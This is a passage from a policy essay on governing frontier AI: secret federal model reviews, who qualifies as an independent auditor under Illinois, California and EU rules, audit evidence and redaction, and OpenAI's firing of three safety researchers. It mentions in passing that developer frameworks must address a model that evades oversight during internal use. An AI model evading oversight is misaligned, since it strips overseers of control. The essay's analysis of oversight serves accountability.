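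The objection applies at least as strongly to the arrangement already in place. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would show its review framework only to the companies taking part. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Even if a public law is expensive to comply with, a small developer can at least read it, lobby against it and plan for it.

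### Clearance and nationality as entry conditions

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information. Some testing is hard to do without one. For example, a tester who measures a model against secret knowledge of how hostile states attack power grids has to see some of that knowledge. The background check may also reveal debts or foreign ties that make a person easy to pressure, and a cleared person who leaks faces prosecution, which deters people more than being sued for breach of contract.

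A security clearance is evidence that the holder is reliable, but not that they can design a good experiment or are independent of the developer. Clearances take time to get, and in the United States they are normally open only to citizens. A government that required one for every examination would exclude most academics and many of the specialists whom companies have recruited from abroad. It would also have influence over the remaining examiners, since those who depend on a clearance for their living may hesitate to criticise the agency that can withdraw it.

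Nationality is a cruder test. It has some use, because a foreign government can order its citizens to hand over secrets or threaten their families, and the United States may struggle to prosecute someone who has gone home. Yet the June order let in any American with an account and locked out the foreign engineers who had helped to build the models. The exemption of 26 June, which let foreign staff back in at particular organisations once officials were satisfied with the safeguards there, suggests that the department found a better test. Checking the employer, the person and the machine protects a model more precisely than checking nationality, although it is slower and takes more officials.

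Nationality rules also burden people who are not seeking secrets. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish AI users' nationality. A university with doctoral students from thirty countries would have to decide which of them could log in to its research tool.

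Allied governments may respond by building or choosing models that Washington can't switch off. The Royal United Services Institute connects the June episode to European plans for home-grown AI, to a British consortium's "fully sovereign" model, and to the appeal of Chinese models that anyone can download. Some of these plans began before the export order. If these plans succeed, American examiners will have less influence over the models that much of the world uses.

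### What secrecy costs

The government has good reasons to keep part of its testing secret. A published list of hacking tasks would show attackers what officials worry about, and it could help a developer keep its model under the threshold. Neither reason justifies withholding the names of the participating companies, the length of reviews or the legal basis of the framework.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's lawsuit, filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking the framework and information about its participants and legal authority. Two weeks later, the government produced 132 pages, so heavily redacted that they showed little beyond the involvement of two senior technology officials, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).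 In early November, the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The public has also lost a source of information. Soon after the June order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A company may now be able to announce that its model has completed a government review without customers knowing whether the model did well, did badly or received only a cursory review. Allied governments are in a similar position. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

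De Mooy's remedy borrows from older export controls. For decades the United States published the encryption key length or computer performance that brought a product under control, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public measure, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers know when to expect a review, followed by secret tests of what the model can do. A computing threshold is easy to check but easy to dodge, since a developer can stop just below it or improve the model afterwards with training that needs little computing power. She would therefore use it only as a first screen and let officials update it. She would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, which would not help anyone write an exploit.

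## Who counts as a qualified and independent auditor

Governments can test models using their own staff and secret information, but much of the current debate is about private auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates. An outside auditor needs the competence to find problems and independence from the company, meaning freedom from ties that could influence what the auditor looks for or reports. Even an honest auditor may miss a serious flaw without the necessary skills. A skilled auditor who owns shares in the company may find the flaw but understate its seriousness.

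### Why the two tests conflict

Few people outside the laboratories have examined an unreleased frontier model, and many of the people who understand such models best gained that knowledge as laboratory employees. They know how a developer tests a model and which steps a team might skip before a launch. They may also own shares in their former employer, have friends there or hope to return. Barring people with these ties would exclude much of the available skill, but requiring hands-on experience would favour them.

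Two reasonable rules on independence can together exclude most of the people qualified to lead an audit of a frontier developer. In a hypothetical pool of 40 such people outside the laboratories, 25 own shares in a laboratory and ten of the others left one within the past year. A law that excluded both groups would leave five people to audit every developer each year.

A law would exclude fewer qualified auditors if it judged conflicts of interest company by company. An auditor with a conflict at one developer could still audit others, since the skills mostly carry over. A careful rule would also cover shares in direct rivals, because someone with shares in OpenAI has no stake in Anthropic's success but might profit from a harsh report on it.

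Waiting for people's ties to fade has a drawback, because someone who left a laboratory three years ago and has sold every share may be fully independent but badly out of date. Krywko reported that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them.

The work also takes two kinds of skill that are rarely found together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's governance, internal controls and evidence. She thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

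An accounting firm with no ties to the developer could ease the shortage by supplying most of an audit team and hiring a few specialists. The specialists would still have to be independent, because their colleagues may not be able to tell when they are being too lenient. Desai mentions one early attempt to combine these skills, a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC. It pairs an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

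### The Illinois Act, clause by clause

Illinois is the first US state to write both tests into a law on frontier developers, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar to earlier laws in California and New York, apart from the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond those laws.

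The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must hire a third party every year to perform an independent audit, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The expertise an auditor needs depends on what the auditor has to check. In Illinois, the auditor checks compliance with a single section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false statements about those risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a developer that faithfully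 follows a weak framework could receive a good audit report.

Accountants already do much of this work, such as comparing a company's rules with its records. But the framework must also cover how the developer judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it responds to a model that evades oversight during internal use. An auditor who has never tested a model for dangerous capabilities will find it hard to tell whether the developer ran its tests properly or only completed the paperwork.

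The Act requires "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". It doesn't specify an exam, a licence or an official to assess that competence, so in practice the developer is the first to judge it, when it signs the contract. The only concrete requirement is experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

A firm that employs no specialists can meet that requirement if it has used specialist contractors. The requirement concerns the firm's experience, so those specialists need not work on the audit itself. A firm could qualify because it hired two respected researchers in 2027, then send a team of generalists to do an audit in 2028. The developer's customers might notice this, because the audit report must list the people involved. The Act also leaves open how much experience is enough, and whether hiring one contractor for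 one month would suffice.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. Frontier AI has no equivalent that everyone accepts. An accounting firm can point to its existing manuals, but a nonprofit that tests models may have to explain why its methods count as best practice.

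The central independence rule bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An auditor that owns part of the developer loses money if its report frightens investors. If the developer owns part of the auditor, it can pressure the auditor's managers. The ban covers both situations, but the Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest".

A 10% shareholding clearly counts, but a loan, a consulting contract or a pension fund that holds a few of the developer's shares is harder to classify. The rule also refers to the auditor as an organisation, without mentioning its staff. For staff, the Act instead requires the audit report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. On a literal reading, a lead auditor could own shares in the developer as long as the report disclosed them.

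The rule on financial interests also omits a developer's affiliates, even though the Act counts their revenue in defining which companies are large. The ban might therefore not apply if the developer's parent company owned the auditor. The Attorney General could argue that such an audit is not "independent", which the Act separately requires, but a court would have to agree.

The state's ownership records would reveal an auditor's stake in a developer only if the stake were very large. Each year a privately held developer must give a state agency a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. An auditor with a 1% stake would appear on neither list, although 1% of a company worth $500 billion is $5 billion.

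The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report and a fee due only if the company passes. The rule can't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again next year, because that hope doesn't depend on the contract's terms.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The auditor can therefore check any passages redacted from the public framework or risk summary. Internal test results and decision records should qualify too, since the list of materials is open-ended. It is less clear whether "materials" includes a conversation with an engineer or time with an unreleased model. An auditor could argue for both because the report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and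 documents alone may not be enough to do so.

In return, the developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on taking notes and copying, keeping or removing material. The right of access depends on what is "reasonably" necessary, but the text does not say that security protocols must be reasonable.

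Suppose a developer let auditors read 3,000 pages in a locked room but forbade all notes. The auditors could check whether a particular document existed, but would struggle to compare a release decision in March with a test result in May. They could argue that the ban denied them the access the Act promises, and the developer could answer that the Act expressly allows restrictions on note-taking. A sensible compromise would let the auditors take notes that stay on the premises, which protects the developer's secrets without making the auditors rely on memory.

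The Act penalizes only developers, so an auditor that exaggerates its competence faces no penalty under it. If a developer fails to have an independent audit done, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost about $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might lose no more than it saved. Hiring an ineligible firm could arguably count as having no audit, but nobody has to approve the choice in advance.

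### What California and the EU add

California's Assembly Bill 1405 combines a state register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Like the Illinois Act, it bars an auditor with a financial interest in the company under audit. It also restricts auditors from taking a job with that company afterwards. The Illinois clauses would not stop an auditor from signing a favourable report and joining the developer days later.

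The prospect of a later job with the audited company can influence an auditor months before anyone makes an offer, and it does not appear in shareholder registers or invoices. But restricting later employment makes auditing less attractive to talented people, because frontier laboratories are among the employers most likely to want them. A ban that covers only the people who worked on the audit and expires after a fixed time would deter fewer recruits than a permanent ban covering the whole firm.

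Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on the business relationship between the auditor and the audited company. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and OpenAI will need one for ChatGPT now that the Commission has designated it. The audit covers compliance with the Act, including its requirements to assess and reduce risks to society, but is not a general inspection of OpenAI's models.

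The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the company or any connected legal entity, which closes the gap that Illinois left for parent companies. It must not have provided other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit began, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it ends. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result.

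| Law | Competence | Ownership and fees | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier-safety experts | No financial interest in either direction; no fee tied to results | Staff conflicts disclosed in the report |
| AB 1405 | Entry on a state register | No financial interest in the company | Restriction on later employment with the company |
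| Article 37 | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence | No conflict of interest; no fee tied to results | No related services for a year before or after; ten-year limit |

The rule on other services could matter most for AI, because so few firms understand AI that a developer may want the same firm to advise and audit it. If a consulting firm helped OpenAI write its risk assessment in June, it could not audit that assessment the following January, because it would be reviewing its own work. Tax advice would probably be acceptable, since it is unrelated to the audit.

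Chen (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, that Anthropic had chosen Accenture for safety evaluations. The choice suggests that large consulting firms will compete for this work, although Accenture's job at Anthropic is not an Article 37 audit. Firms of that size sell many services, and the European rule would make them choose between advising a company on a subject and auditing it. Illinois has no specific rule on this, so the outcome there would depend on how a court read "independent" and on the independence rules in whatever auditing standards applied.

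The ten-year limit is much less useful because an auditor could get far too comfortable with a company long before it applies. If OpenAI's first audit takes place in 2027, the limit would not force it to change auditors until 2037, and ChatGPT has existed only since 2022.

Article 37 is also vaguer than Illinois about technical skill. It requires proven expertise in risk management and "technical competence and capabilities", without mentioning AI. That made sense for a law about social networks and online shops, but an auditor could have a strong record on illegal listings and know little about why a language model gives a made-up polling date. Article 37 is more demanding about character, requiring proven objectivity and professional ethics. Auditors can prove these mainly by following a code of practice or a suitable standard, which is easier in an established profession than in a new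 field whose codes are unfinished.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The company operates internal controls, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

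The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Desai objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

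She has a commercial reason to raise the point, because her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Strict entry rules would bring it business and keep out some cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, acknowledges this benefit and argues that a credible market protects the public and protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

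The criticism still holds. Mascellino's account of the accord lists no qualifications for the external auditor and no test of what makes one independent. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" makes the promise looser still, because an evaluator could test a model for hacking ability without ever examining whether the company's controls work. Desai wants technical expertise as well as accreditation, and standards that smaller developers can afford, so her remedy does not simply favour firms like hers.

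The timetable makes the missing definition more urgent. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors must therefore be hired at least a month before the standards are due. A developer might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own advice. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

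These early appointments could also influence who qualifies in Illinois. A firm that spends 2027 working for a signatory, with a few specialists under contract, will have the experience that the Illinois Act requires in 2028, and its rivals will find that experience harder to get. If the companies choose lenient firms now, those firms may look like the most competent candidates when the law takes effect.

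The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if a state agency has designated it. Among other conditions, the federal document must require independent audits on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The accord is a voluntary promise that doesn't define an auditor, so it would have trouble meeting that condition. CDT warns that badly designed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and letting developers replace a demanding audit with an undefined one would create that risk.

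### Three candidates

Suppose three organisations apply to audit a developer covered by all three sets of rules. The first is a nonprofit that has eight experienced model evaluators and receives $50,000 a year in free model credits from the developer. The second is an accounting firm with a century of experience with company records and no AI staff. The third is a start-up consisting of three engineers who left the developer eight months ago, two of whom still own shares in the developer.

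| Candidate | Illinois Act | AB 1405's independence rules | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Probably passes; status of the credits unclear | Status of the credits unclear | Probably passes if it has done no related work for the developer |
| Accounting firm | Fails for now on competence | Probably passes | Probably fails on technical competence unless it adds specialists |
| Start-up | Probably competent; founders' shares unclear | Founders' shares unclear | Probably fails on conflict of interest |

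The nonprofit easily meets the Illinois requirement for experience with frontier-safety experts, because it employs eight of them. But if it has only ever tested models, it might not know how to establish whether a manager had the authority to stop a release and whether the manager used that authority. Hiring an experienced auditor of internal controls would help.

The free credits are harder to judge. They give the nonprofit no share of the developer's profits, and it would be odd to forbid a $50,000 gift when the Act allows the developer to pay a much larger audit fee. But the Act specifically permits payment for the auditor's services, and the credits are a gift. The nonprofit may also depend on them for its other research and fear losing them. The Act has no definition that settles this, so the nonprofit's safest course is to give up the credits and have the audit contract cover any model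 use the audit needs.

Under Article 37, past work might matter more than the credits. If the developer had paid the nonprofit six months earlier to test ChatGPT's answers for its risk assessment, that would probably count as a related service, and the nonprofit would have to wait before auditing the developer. Illinois has no such waiting period, even though its Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An organisation that carried out those assessments could later audit whether the developer had done what it said it would do about them. Its knowledge would be useful, but it would be unlikely to report that its own tests had been too shallow.

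The accounting firm, by contrast, fails the Illinois competence test today because it has never employed or contracted with frontier-safety experts. It could hire some, but the Act requires experience, and it is unclear whether a contract signed a week before the audit would count. A cautious firm would start with a smaller project in 2027. The firm could bring in specialists sooner under Article 37, because the Commission's detailed rules let several organisations, including subcontractors, carry out an audit together.

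An audit firm that otherwise looks independent may have a financial interest in the developer through its pension fund. If the developer is a listed company such as Alphabet, almost any broad stock market fund will own some of its shares. Accountants have long had detailed rules that distinguish direct holdings from trivial indirect ones. The Illinois Act has no such threshold and, if read as an absolute ban, would exclude nearly every large firm over stakes too small to plausibly influence anyone. AB 1405's ban on financial interests would need a similar allowance for trivial holdings. Even if AB 1405's register listed the firm, a reader would still have to find out whether anyone there understood AI.

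The start-up's founders probably know the developer's systems better than either rival does. They have worked on frontier safety, and the start-up has employed them since it opened, so it can claim the experience that Illinois requires. But eight months is not long, and building a model's safeguards does not show that someone can audit them.

The two founders' shares in the developer ought to disqualify them, but the Illinois Act does not clearly do so. The Act prohibits a financial interest held by "the third party", and the founders own the shares personally. A court might treat a three-person company and its owners as the same thing, or it might decide that the legislature meant to deal with individuals through disclosure. In the second case, the founders could audit the developer if they disclosed their shares in the report, even if those shares made up most of their wealth. The rule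 plainly covers the reverse situation, in which the developer has invested in the start-up.

The answer is firmer under Article 37, because its general ban on conflicts of interest is broad enough to cover both the founders' shares and their review of systems they helped build. Selling the shares would resolve only the first conflict. AB 1405's restriction on later employment would not cover the founders' past jobs, though it might stop them from returning to the developer after a favorable audit.

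The start-up could audit a different developer much more easily. The founders would not be checking their own work and would own no shares in the company they audited. They would still own part of its competitor. The Illinois rule does not cover that stake, but a European regulator might consider it. If they sold those shares, they could be among the best auditors available.

Illinois could resolve most of these doubts with a short definition of "financial interest" that covered owners and lead staff, excluded tiny holdings through broad funds, and specified whether gifts and shares in rivals count. The state agency that administers the Act must include any recommended changes in a report due by 1 January 2029. The audit duty will have applied for a year by then, so unless the legislature acts sooner, developers and their lawyers will decide what the term means for the first round of audits.

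## Conduct standards for audits: evidence, confidentiality and reporting

A competent and independent auditor can still do a bad audit by examining too little or letting the company soften the report. The rules meant to prevent this come from an Illinois law, a California law, individual contracts and the practices of a few evaluators, none of which covers a whole audit.

A hypothetical 2028 audit under the Illinois Act illustrates when each rule applies. In its published framework, the developer promises that senior staff will review the risk assessment of any new model before employees use it extensively. The auditor finds that engineers began using a new model on 3 March and that senior staff finished the review on 20 March.

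### Agreeing the scope

An audit begins with an engagement letter, the contract that sets out what the auditor will examine, against which criteria and with what access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise, and each purpose needs a different contract. OpenAI describes its work with outside testers as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to assess a capability. That freedom suits an evaluator, but an auditor needs written criteria so that the developer can't dismiss an unwelcome finding as outside the audit's scope.

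The Illinois Act supplies the main audit criteria, and a developer that buys a narrower audit does not comply with the Act. The engagement letter must still specify which internal systems the auditor may search and which employees it may interview alone. A public pledge, such as Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access, is a poor substitute for these terms.

Limiting an investigation's scope can hide as much as redacting its report. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested. The senator could question the time limit without having seen the logs because the investigators had published the dates.

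The letter should also list each team member's ties to the company, so the auditor can replace someone before work starts. Illinois requires this disclosure only in the final report, when it is too late to change the team.

### Gathering enough evidence

Neither state specifies how much evidence is enough, so the auditor must judge what would convince a sceptical reader. In the imaginary case, a manager's assurance that the review came first would not be enough. The auditor should compare the dated record of the review with server logs showing when engineers first opened the model, since the manager probably could not have altered the logs.

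Sampling can save work when there are many decisions to check. Suppose the developer approved 300 requests to use unreleased models that year. If the auditor checks 60 at random and finds that the review came before the approval every time, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the approvals, or 15, came before the review. But even one such approval might concern the company's most dangerous model, so the auditor should check every approval for that model and sample the rest.

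### Keeping secrets without hiding dangers

Illinois leaves confidentiality largely to the contract between developer and auditor. The developer can require secrecy, and the Act contains no exception for an auditor who discovers an urgent danger. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The auditor has no such duty. It could use the channel the state must set up for public reports, but that might breach its confidentiality agreement. The engagement letter should expressly permit such reports.

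California's legislature considered a confidentiality rule for auditors and then dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill, under which an auditor could disclose a client's secrets only with written permission or in one of these circumstances:

- to obey a subpoena or a summons that a court could enforce;
- to defend itself in a case brought by the client;
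- to answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator;
- to consult another enrolled auditor or undergo a review of its professional standards;
- to sell or merge its practice, under a nondisclosure agreement;
- where state or federal law specifically permitted it.

The text that became law on 9 September 2026, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), contains none of this. Confidentiality in California therefore also depends mostly on the contract, and a developer could try to forbid an auditor even to consult a colleague. The dropped exceptions would not have solved the problem of urgent danger, because they let an auditor answer a regulator's questions but not volunteer a warning.

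### What the Illinois report must contain

The Illinois General Assembly specified seven elements for the auditor's report. In the imaginary case, they might look like this:

| Required element | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has substantially complied | Yes, apart from one material deviation |
| Material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and any recommendations | Engineers used the model for 17 days before the review finished; the company called this a pilot; the framework should define a pilot |
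| Detailed assessment of internal controls, including the power of senior staff | The head of safety could object to early use but could not stop it |
| Personnel involved in the audit | Five names |
| Procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts | One member once worked for the developer and did not assess former colleagues |
| Methods and the nature of the information reviewed | Server logs, review records, 60 sampled approvals and 14 interviews |
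| Lead auditor's signature certifying the results | Signed |

"Substantially" gives the auditor some discretion. A developer that published one document a day late could still pass, but one that routinely skipped its reviews should not. The Act doesn't define a threshold between these cases, so two auditors could describe the same 17 days differently.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state emergency management agency, which administers the Act. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

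These grounds for redaction are narrower than those for restricting the auditor. A developer can impose security protocols to protect "confidential business information", but the redaction rule doesn't include that phrase. For example, an embarrassing email about a rushed launch may be confidential without being a trade secret. The developer could make the auditor read it in a locked room, but would struggle to justify redacting it from the report.

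State officials can request the audit report, but they may see no more of it than the public does because the Act allows the developer to redact their copy too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, though the Act does not specify how.

### What California's law kept and dropped

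AB 1405 regulates the auditor more than the company. From January 2029, it will apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report the audit's scope and results, say whether the company followed its own safety standards within that scope, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate.

California requires the auditor to list anything within the scope that it did not assess, along with material gaps in its evidence or access. However, the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Illinois requires only a description of the methods and information used, so readers have to work out what was missing.

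An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The signed law omits that clause, but it still requires auditors to use impartial judgment in reporting their findings and to sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements. A deliberately false report would breach those duties, and the auditor could lose its registration.

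Licensed accountants can comply with AB 1405 by following the rules of the AICPA, whose code explicitly forbids knowing misrepresentation and protects clients' confidential information. On both subjects, auditors who don't use this route are bound only by the bill's general duties and their contracts.

Legislators also weakened the restriction on later employment. The earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit, which leaves almost the same gap as the Illinois Act.

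California has stricter record-keeping rules than Illinois. In California, auditors must keep whatever they give the company, and the documents that support their results, for at least ten years. Illinois instead requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The Illinois Act does not require auditors to keep their working papers, and it lets the developer forbid them to retain materials.

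These rules could conflict if a developer ordered one audit to satisfy both states. California law would require the auditor to keep evidence for ten years, while Illinois law would allow the developer to stop that evidence from leaving its premises. They could store the evidence in a sealed archive on the developer's premises and give the auditor a contractual right to consult it, but it is unclear whether California would accept that the auditor had "retained" documents it did not physically control. An archive run by a third party would be safer.

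### When the auditor and developer disagree

The developer in the imaginary case might accept the dates but argue that a pilot run by 40 engineers, in a company of 3,000 employees, was not "extensive" use. A good engagement letter would let the developer read a draft, correct factual errors and supply more evidence, but leave the conclusions to the auditor. Illinois requires the report to give the rationale for a deviation, so readers should also see the developer's argument, and some may agree that a small pilot was reasonable.

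A developer has more influence before the report is final. The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, but the Act doesn't say when the auditor must deliver it. The developer could keep a draft under discussion for months, or end the contract and hire another firm. To prevent this, the letter could give the developer ten working days to comment and require the auditor to deliver its report after that. It could also allow an auditor who leaves early to explain why publicly.

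The developer decides what to redact. If it removed both dates as trade secrets, readers would know that the review was late but not whether it was late by a day or a year. The Attorney General can sue a developer for publishing a report that breaks the rules, but may have seen only the redacted copy. The auditor knows what is missing but has no role under the Act after delivering the report.

| | Who decides the findings | Who decides the redactions | What readers see |
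|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Auditor | Developer, unless the Attorney General sues successfully | Developer's summary, redacted report and reasons for redactions |
| California audit | Auditor | No rule in AB 1405 | Nothing, unless the company releases the report |
| Hugging Face investigation | Investigators | OpenAI | Report with the investigators' statement on redactions |

The Hugging Face report is a useful model for Illinois because Wijk and colleagues put their statement about OpenAI's redactions at the top. An Illinois auditor could negotiate the right to add a similar statement to the published copy, and to say so if the developer had cut something important.

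Auditors can also draft reports so that redactions don't obscure the findings. For example, an auditor can write "more than two weeks late" in the main report and put the exact dates in an annex. Few developers could claim that the phrase reveals a trade secret, and readers would still understand the finding if the developer redacted the annex.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not say what the information was.

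The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni was also involved. A week after the first report, the three told the company's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They argued that if OpenAI could suddenly fire people for conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, nobody there would know what was allowed.

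According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

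OpenAI disputes this. It said that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

The two accounts differ most on whether the rules were clear. Outsiders cannot settle that without seeing the policies and the messages. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to control what its staff told METR, which also works with OpenAI's competitors. But an evaluator will learn little from employees who fear they could lose their jobs for answering frankly.

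A written rule on contact, agreed before the investigation, could have avoided much of this. It would name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and list what they can share without asking. These employees would use a channel that keeps a copy of every message. For anything not on the list, a named manager would have one working day to approve or refuse the disclosure, and the evaluator would learn of any refusal. The company could not punish an employee who followed the rule, even if it later regretted what they had shared. The rule would not protect someone who secretly sent files outside the channel.

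If OpenAI's complaint against Korbak was only about his contact with METR, this rule would have settled it, because the company could have checked his messages against the list. It might not have settled Balesni's case, since work with other companies is not always part of an evaluation. OpenAI did not say publicly what it thought Wang had done.

The staff protections in the Illinois Act would not solve this problem. They cover safety employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. That section does not list auditors as recipients, so an employee who told an auditor about a skipped safety test would have no express protection under it. Legislators could add auditors, but routine answers to an evaluator's questions would still need a contact rule, because most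 reveal neither a danger nor a violation.

### Do accepted auditing standards exist?

The Illinois Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told California legislators that AI auditing had no comprehensive standards and no robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that many AI audit firms already existed, largely because of New York City's hiring law, and that auditors could get certificates from several professional bodies. This reply does not address the objection about standards, because the existence of firms does not show that they agree on how to audit a frontier model.

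The objection is still too broad, because accountants have long had "attestation" standards for examining subjects other than financial statements. These standards cover matters such as planning, evidence and documentation. Under AB 1405, accountants may follow the AICPA's version. An auditor needs little more than these standards to establish whether a review finished before engineers started using a model.

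Standards for judging the quality of a developer's safety tests are much weaker. In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the EU published guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It does not cover red teaming or tests of AI agents, so an auditor cannot use it to show that a developer gave its model too little time or too few tools in a hacking test.

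Evaluators have made more progress on what to tell readers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks them to state which risk or opportunity they are testing for and what kind of user the test represents, because a model that gives an ordinary user no dangerous help may still help a skilled attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises the Canadian position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as weapons datasets and jailbreak methods. But notes from one of the network's discussions, published by UK AISI, leave open what evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be.

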